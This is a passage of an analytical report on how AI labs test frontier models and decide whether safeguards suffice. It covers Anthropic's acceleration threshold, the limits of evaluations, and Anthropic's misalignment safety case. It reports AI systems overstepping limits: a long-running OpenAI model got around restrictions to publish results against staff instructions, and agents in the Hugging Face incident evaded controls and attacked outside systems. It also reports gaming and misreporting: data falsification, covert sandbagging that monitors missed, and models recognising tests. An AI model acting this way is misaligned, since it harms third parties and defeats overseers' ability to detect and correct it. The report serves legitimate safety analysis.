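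It is harder to tell whether a lower threshold has been crossed. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes for better methods to halve the computing power needed for a given result, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A fivefold acceleration would probably stand out against a baseline that uncertain, but a twofold one might not. Anthropic's threshold therefore gives an earlier warning, but there will be more argument about whether the warning is real.

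#### How Anthropic's test changed during 2026

In February, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based this judgment about Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated.

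In its original review of that argument, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could fully automate it.

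By the time of Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic was looking at the pace of progress directly. Its index of benchmark scores had started to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the bend in the trend. That increase might have met a threshold based only on speed. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, though *Overview* describes this as the company's least confident verdict yet.

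The July revision of the policy defined a doubling in more detail. As Zinner explains, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without a significant contribution from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such a contribution. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. These conditions guard against a false alarm when a company buys more computers or hires more people, but they also require the company to make several more judgements about itself.

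The policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much they can differ. Progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods might have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods, in turn, takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²).

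Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates a speed-up of about tenfold, though this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of around twelvefold, but METR's criticism of the February survey is a reason not to rely much on such reports. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, AI will already have transformed the work inside a lab by the time the lab meets the threshold.

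#### The November determination

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it remained below that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just under two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

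The difference between 1.97 and 2 is unimportant when the measurement is this uncertain. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

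The choice of models also affects the estimate. Anthropic has models that it uses only internally, including one that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Someone who could see only the public models would have had weaker evidence of a change.

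People who knew the evidence well disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by 15 July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, concluded in early November that Anthropic had already met it.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it gave its own answer in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

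In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card concerns one model, which did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, while the filing concerns how fast the whole company expects to improve its models. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, therefore treated the filing as a strong precursor to a formal finding that a model had crossed a threshold, but not as the finding itself.

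The determination committed Anthropic to the measures it had planned for this threshold, but did not require it to stop. One measure is to log critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Another is to run alignment tests that examine models' internal workings and try to provoke bad behaviour. A third, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, was already in place.

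The determination's effect on Anthropic's duties to delay is less clear. Those duties apply only to models that have crossed this threshold, and Anthropic did not name any such model. However, the November filing dropped an earlier sentence saying that the company had designated none. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

#### Can such a threshold give warning in time?

One objection to a threshold based on the pace of progress is that it comes too late. Researchers have to find better methods, train a model with them and test it, and they need several such models before they can see a new trend. By then, research has been faster for months. METR's judgement that Anthropic might have met the threshold by 15 July appeared on 5 November. OpenAI adds to the delay by requiring the acceleration to last for several months.

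Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by letting the company act on an acceleration it expects. The November determination suggests that the provision can work, since Anthropic reached it before it thought any released model had crossed the threshold. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't identify the models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

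A lab can also measure changes in its own operations, which could show up earlier than changes in benchmark results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures can't replace a measure of progress, because AI could do most of a lab's work while a shortage of computing power for experiments still holds up progress.

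A lab could also commit in advance to a threshold that an outside body measures. One proposal would have OpenAI halt when its models can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate. This threshold would be easier to check than a fivefold acceleration and harder to reinterpret as a model approached it. But measuring it would require tasks of that length, and METR's hardest tasks were already too easy in June to put an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities.

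## Can the tests miss something dangerous?

A lab's tests can miss a danger because the testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities, because the test is too easy or too short, or because the model recognises the test and behaves differently. These errors are hard to notice because a worrying score usually leads to more testing, while a reassuring one lets the lab move on.

### What a clean result is worth

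Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model, wants to know whether Larch can break into well-defended networks. Before testing, staff estimate a 30 percent chance that it can. Their test detects the ability in 80 percent of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of those that don't. The test doesn't detect the ability in Larch.

Out of 1,000 models in Larch's position, 300 would have the ability, and the test would miss 60 of them. It would clear 630 of the 700 harmless ones. Of the 690 clean results, 60 would be wrong, so there is still about a 9 percent chance that Larch has the ability. If weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 50 percent, the chance is about 19 percent (150 of 780). If detection fell to 10 percent, the test would flag dangerous and harmless models equally often, and the chance after a clean result would be 30 percent, the same as before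 the test.

A second test as good as the first would cut the 9 percent to about 2 percent, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If Larch passed the first by hiding its ability, it would probably pass the second the same way. The lab also has to guess the detection rate, because measuring it would require a set of models already known to be dangerous.

Labs usually test a model's behavior by counting failures over many trials, but finding none doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, a lab can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

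OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a much larger example. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks based on its staff's work and found no behaviour at the highest severity level, which means misconduct that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000. That limit holds only if OpenAI's monitor would have recognised every case and the simulated tasks resemble the ones Astra will be given later.

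### Weak elicitation

A model can do much better with good tools and instructions than in a test without them, and researchers call this difference the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Apollo Research that models which fail without tools often succeed with them. A test score therefore reflects how a model performs in one setup, and an attacker may have a better one.

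Refusals alone can falsely reassure a lab that mistakes them for ignorance. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra scored 63 percent, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning level, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. The true figure is probably in between. For its harder biology tests, OpenAI avoids much of this problem by also testing a helpful-only version of the model.

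How much effort testers put in also affects what a test finds. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before its release, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and had it work on a widely used browser. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

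The two groups used different targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time or extra agents. But if OpenAI had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound and notes that longer runs, other tools or further training could reveal more. Even further training may not reveal everything the model can do, because a model that recognises the training's purpose could hold back during it, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns.

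### Saturated and leaked tests

A saturated test can't set an upper limit on a model's ability. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of progress, has run into this problem. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Most of the tasks used for the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

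Models soon became too capable for the tests to measure precisely. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a lab had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, it could not have told from that result whether the model had crossed it.

With few hard tasks left, the results also depend more on the analysts' choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one error lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on those for older models.

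METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the updated results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and they say in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year, and test designers would have to lengthen their tasks just as quickly.

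Tests with longer tasks are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it would rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 32 hours in less than six months. AI cannot yet design the missing tests either. Newsroom America reported that when METR had models propose new evaluations, its staff judged none of the proposals useful.

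METR's measurements are more reliable for showing how fast models improve than how capable a particular model is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A lab deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold usually needs to know how capable that model is, not how fast models are improving.

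Benchmarks can also make models look more capable than they are in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that AI agents do worse on messier ones. Real attacks are messy, so a long time horizon doesn't by itself show that a model could carry one out.

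Tests that leak into a model's training data usually overstate its ability. OpenAI gave Astra a public benchmark of attacks on known browser flaws, and it got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory alone can't explain its ability.

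An inflated score can still give false reassurance later. If an older model did well because it had memorised the answers, a newer one with real skill may seem little better. Leaks are more directly dangerous in tests of behaviour, because a model that has learned the test has also learned which response the testers want.

Some low scores are hard to trust for other reasons. In a test of which proteins would bind to a target, Sol scored 7.6 percent. Astra scored zero, and so did its helpful-only version, which makes refusals an unlikely explanation. Astra is generally the stronger model, so its lower score is a reason to doubt the test. OpenAI retired the test after finding, among other problems, that a label left in the test environment had given some earlier versions of the model a hint about the answers.

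### Tests shorter than real use

Some failures appear only when a model works for a long time. If a model had a 0.1 percent chance of breaking a rule with each action, it would break one at least once in about 5 percent of 50-action tests and about 86 percent of 2,000-action jobs. The real chance is unlikely to stay constant, and a model that meets repeated obstacles may become more likely to break a rule.

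OpenAI encountered this problem with a research model built to work independently for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The task's instructions called for a public post, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour getting past restrictions that should have blocked outside access. The same restrictions had looked adequate with earlier, less persistent models because those models gave up on that part of the task.

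OpenAI found two reasons long runs differ from short ones. Its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a run went on, and a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

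When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

### Models that recognise tests

A longer test won't help if the model behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research found remarks showing this awareness in 41 percent of Astra's samples at a high level of reasoning effort, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum level, Astra's figure was 51 percent.

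In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its testing, and it concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, it had Astra continue old staff conversations. Another AI model then compared each simulated session with the original and mistook the simulated one for the real one 43 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of its sessions, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol.

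Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent. This is fairly good evidence that Astra's improvement doesn't come just from recognising tests.

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Astra has much more control than Sol over what it writes there. When OpenAI gave models arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, Astra followed them in 61 percent of its medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16 percent for Sol. Astra can also solve longer problems without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found that at a 50 percent success rate, Astra could solve maths problems this way that take people about 31 minutes, compared with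 under four minutes for Sol. UK AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges that seemed, by accident, to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, these results overstate the danger.

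UK AISI gave a good reason not to dismiss them on those grounds. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

### Sandbagging

To check whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, a drop that could easily take a model below a warning level. OpenAI then had another AI model search the two models' reasoning for signs of deliberate failure.

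| What OpenAI tested | Share of deliberate failures detected |
|---|---|
| Sol, dangerous-knowledge questions, reasoning only | Nearly 100 percent |
| Astra, dangerous-knowledge questions, reasoning only | Less than 11 percent |
| Astra, software tasks, reasoning only | None |
| Astra, dangerous-knowledge questions, first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring | Close to none |
| Astra, software tasks, first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring | 2.1 percent |

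In all these cases, OpenAI had also told the model to avoid detection. The regular monitoring covered the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but an intentionally wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

The experiment shows what Astra can do when instructed, but it is not evidence that Astra sandbags on its own. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught about as much as before. In a separate hacking test, however, Astra wrote much less reasoning when given the same information, and the monitor missed more of its attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the loss of visibility as a trend the company takes seriously, but maintains that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall.

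Astra's ability to hide its reasoning also has limits. OpenAI gave it difficult maths problems to solve secretly while it did other work, and a monitor that could see everything always detected this. Astra apparently can't disguise long reasoning as something else, but choosing a wrong answer takes very little reasoning.

This is a marked change from the previous year. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same kind of review would provide much weaker evidence about Astra.

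Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it gives no reason to doubt OpenAI's finding that Astra's cyber abilities are Critical. It matters where OpenAI relied on low scores to judge that Astra was below the Critical level in biology and below the High level in AI self-improvement. In biology, Astra scored below the warning level on all four current tests for Critical ability. OpenAI had set those levels provisionally, basing three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Nothing suggests that Astra underperformed on purpose in these tests, but reading its reasoning would not have been a reliable way to find out.

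### Monitored use and the Hugging Face incident

In its July account of the long-running model, OpenAI argued that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Its answer is to release a model in stages. A small group uses the model first under monitoring, and OpenAI pauses or withdraws it if something goes wrong. The company then turns the failures into new tests before giving more people access. The long-running model supports OpenAI's case, since limited use revealed the problem and OpenAI suspended access.

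That approach assumes that monitoring covers the model from the first stage, that staff recognise and report problems, and that any early harm is small enough to undo. Even in OpenAI's successful example, the last assumption only partly held. The company quickly withdrew the model's public post, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

The other two assumptions failed in the same month, July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

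OpenAI was running many copies of its models as separate agents, mainly copies of an internal research model that it did not plan to release. To see what they could do, it left out many of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to work offline, and most were not allowed to communicate with one another. They got around both restrictions and began looking for answers to their test problems on other companies' systems. According to Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

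OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed came from those 198. Many agents kept trying increasingly risky approaches when they should have stopped. Their efforts did not improve their scores, so someone who looked only at the test results would have seen no sign of the attack.

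The agents' communication also undermines the statistics that labs use to interpret tests. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but here one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. A thousand runs without incident would have been little help in predicting what would happen once the agents found a way to share information.

OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, a team at the company had seen agents communicating and gaining unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand how significant those events were, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.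 Three days later, an OpenAI security alert led to the investigation that connected the attack to OpenAI's own models.

A defender of staged release could reasonably say that OpenAI had failed to apply the approach, so the incident doesn't show that the approach is unsound. OpenAI's later experiments give this view some support. In a similar test, the instructions and controls that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and extended its monitoring to the kind of tests that had gone wrong.

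Better coverage will help most with misbehaviour that leaves visible traces. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated version of the company's systems, a specialised monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. Astra did better against the regular monitoring system, sometimes avoiding triggering the top-priority alert used to call in the security team.

Monitored use by staff is also much better for finding misaligned behaviour than for finding dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's employees are unlikely to ask a model for help with a biological weapon at work, so months of trouble-free internal use would reveal little about what a determined attacker could get from it. A lab still has to rely on capability tests and attempts to break its safeguards to find that out.

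## How does a lab decide that its safeguards are good enough?

Once a lab treats a threshold as crossed, its decision depends on how much risk remains with its safeguards in place and how much risk it is prepared to accept. Evidence can improve its estimate of the remaining risk, but the lab has to choose how much danger it may impose on other people, because testing can't determine that.

Suppose 20 people a year would seriously try to get Larch's help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so one person a year gets through. If one in 1,000 of those who get through would then carry out an attack they couldn't have managed otherwise, Larch adds roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. Safeguards that stop 99 percent would cut this to one in 5,000. The lab can measure how often its safeguards fail against its own red team, but it has to guess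 how many people will try and how many would succeed. Even if it knew all these figures exactly, it would still have to decide whether one in 5,000 is low enough.

### What OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI gives its staff a procedure for assessing safeguards. For each plausible route to severe harm, staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure whether each one works, and set an "efficacy threshold" it has to reach. For Larch, they might require the screening software to catch 98 percent of the dangerous conversations in a test set. The safeguards and tests that OpenAI lists are only examples, so staff can set the thresholds case by case.

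Estimating the total risk from the separate safeguards is harder. If Larch's refusals fail 10 percent of the time and the screening software misses 10 percent of what gets past them, only 1 percent of dangerous requests succeed. But if one way of wording a request gets past both, the figure could be close to 10 percent. OpenAI leaves this judgement to its Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release once it is "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

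OpenAI does not specify a numerical limit on the risk or a required level of confidence. A committee could comply with the framework whether it accepted a one-in-100 chance of severe harm or refused a one-in-a-million chance.

The standard can also depend on what competitors do. The committee considers the risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

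If the danger is a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five arguments that staff could make:

- The model can't carry out the harm by itself.
- It applies human values reliably, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop it.
- It lacks the access it would need.

The first argument weakens as models become more capable. The second and third depend largely on tests of behaviour, which are hard to interpret when a model recognises them. Oversight and restricted access require less trust in the model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their restrictions, and nobody was monitoring them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.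 That error led directly to the company misjudging its safeguards.

### Safety cases in other industries

A safety case makes this kind of judgement easier to inspect. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases have already been used in industries where failures can kill people. The writer of a safety case starts with a general claim, such as that a reactor is safe to operate, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one, so that a critic can identify which claim fails.

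In British nuclear power, the operator has to write the safety case and keep it up to date, and a regulator examines it. This puts the burden on the operator to show that the plant is safe, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Similarly, before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which by convention means less than about once in a billion flight hours.

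Because nobody could test an aircraft for a billion hours, engineers combine the measured failure rates of its parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours (0.001³). Engineers also have to show that no single event, such as a fire, could disable all three.

A safety case can still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They missed the design flaws that they should have found while preparing the safety case.

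AI developers have no table of failure rates for the parts of a model, and a model, unlike a mechanical part, might behave differently during an inspection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should still be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, which leaves someone to decide what risk is unacceptable.

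### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a detailed example of such an argument. It covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

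Anthropic considered the danger that a model with extensive access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight pathways Anthropic examined. A model could deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could hide flaws in code or poison training data to help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

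Anthropic then separated misalignment it knew about from misalignment it might have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely the protections are to fail.

| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion | Main support |
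|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | An estimate of ability, which tests can inform but not settle |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Experience with the misbehaviour seen so far |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | Past models, experiments, analysis of training and alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low | Similar but weaker evidence, and a judgement about ability |
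| 5. Protection against known and context-dependent misalignment | Likely to prevent catastrophe | Monitoring, and reasoning about how a model would act |
| 6. Protection against unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe | Mostly judgement |
| 7. Coverage of the possible threats | Sufficient | Judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low | Judgement about difficulty and motive |

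#### What Anthropic would notice

Claim 1 is about covert capabilities, meaning a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Several later claims depend on Claim 1 because Anthropic often concludes that a problem is absent because it hasn't seen it. That inference is sound only if Anthropic probably would have seen the problem if it existed.

In OpenAI's sandbagging experiment, monitors missed most of the answers that Astra got wrong on purpose, which shows how a lab could misjudge its safeguards. The result also shows that a frontier model can have at least one strong covert ability, though it doesn't refute a claim about Anthropic's models.

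Claim 2 is about misbehaviour that Anthropic has seen. Anthropic found this misbehaviour concerning but not catastrophic, and thought the models were mainly trying too hard to complete their tasks. It acknowledged that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. Its list of known misbehaviour was also incomplete, because it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 in UK AISI's cybersecurity testing.

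#### Four arguments against hidden misalignment

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. Taken together, they lead it to judge severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", though each supports a weaker judgement on its own. Earlier models trained in similar ways had shown no such misalignment, so Anthropic considered it "unlikely" in the new ones. Anthropic had also deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, and their misbehaviour was easy to spot. It thought ordinary training was "somewhat unlikely" to produce anything similar, though the Hugging Face incident had reduced its confidence. It also judged misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on an analysis of how it had trained the new models, and "unlikely" based on its alignment tests.

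Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose each of the four cuts the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three. Together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But a model that could hide its misalignment from Anthropic might pass the alignment tests, and the earlier models might have done the same. The arguments from the tests and from earlier models would then be worth little, and the other two would cut the odds by a factor of only nine.

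The argument from earlier models also resembles the reasoning behind the Nimrod's safety case, but it is weaker in one respect because each new AI model has new abilities, whereas the Nimrod was the same aircraft year after year.

Claim 4 rests on similar arguments, but misalignment that appears only in particular situations is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. That may well be true of Mythos 5, but the argument becomes less reassuring as models improve.

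#### Whether Anthropic would stop the harm

For most threats from internal use, Claim 5 depends on a chain of four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many would happen where Anthropic has monitoring, the monitoring would detect at least one, and Anthropic would respond in time.

Monitors are much more likely to catch a model that makes repeated attempts. If they catch 30 percent of attempts, they have about a 97 percent chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the chance is 30 percent if the model acts only once, and could be close to zero if all ten attempts exploit the same blind spot.

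Anthropic's own incidents are evidence about the last two steps. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

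The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic in a letter for taking about three months to discover an incident from April. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

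These incidents happened in tests, so they don't directly contradict a claim about internal use, but they show that a harmful action can be fully recorded and still go undetected because nobody reads the record. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. This is considerable evidence that such incidents are rare, although Anthropic relied on one of its own models to recognise them.

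A safeguard also has to be switched on to give any protection, however well it performs in tests. Anthropic disclosed in the same Risk Report that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the document. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public.

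#### The claims that rest on judgement

Anthropic is least confident about Claim 6, that its protections would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. The company thinks this is only "somewhat likely", so it relies mainly on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely.

The words allow very different estimates of the combined risk. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a one in 20 chance of hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 55 percent chance that the protections would contain it. The chance of uncontained misalignment would then be about one in 44 (0.05 × 0.45). Another reader might choose one in 1,000 and 75 percent, which gives one in 4,000 (0.001 × 0.25). Both readings are reasonable, but the resulting risks differ by a factor of 90.

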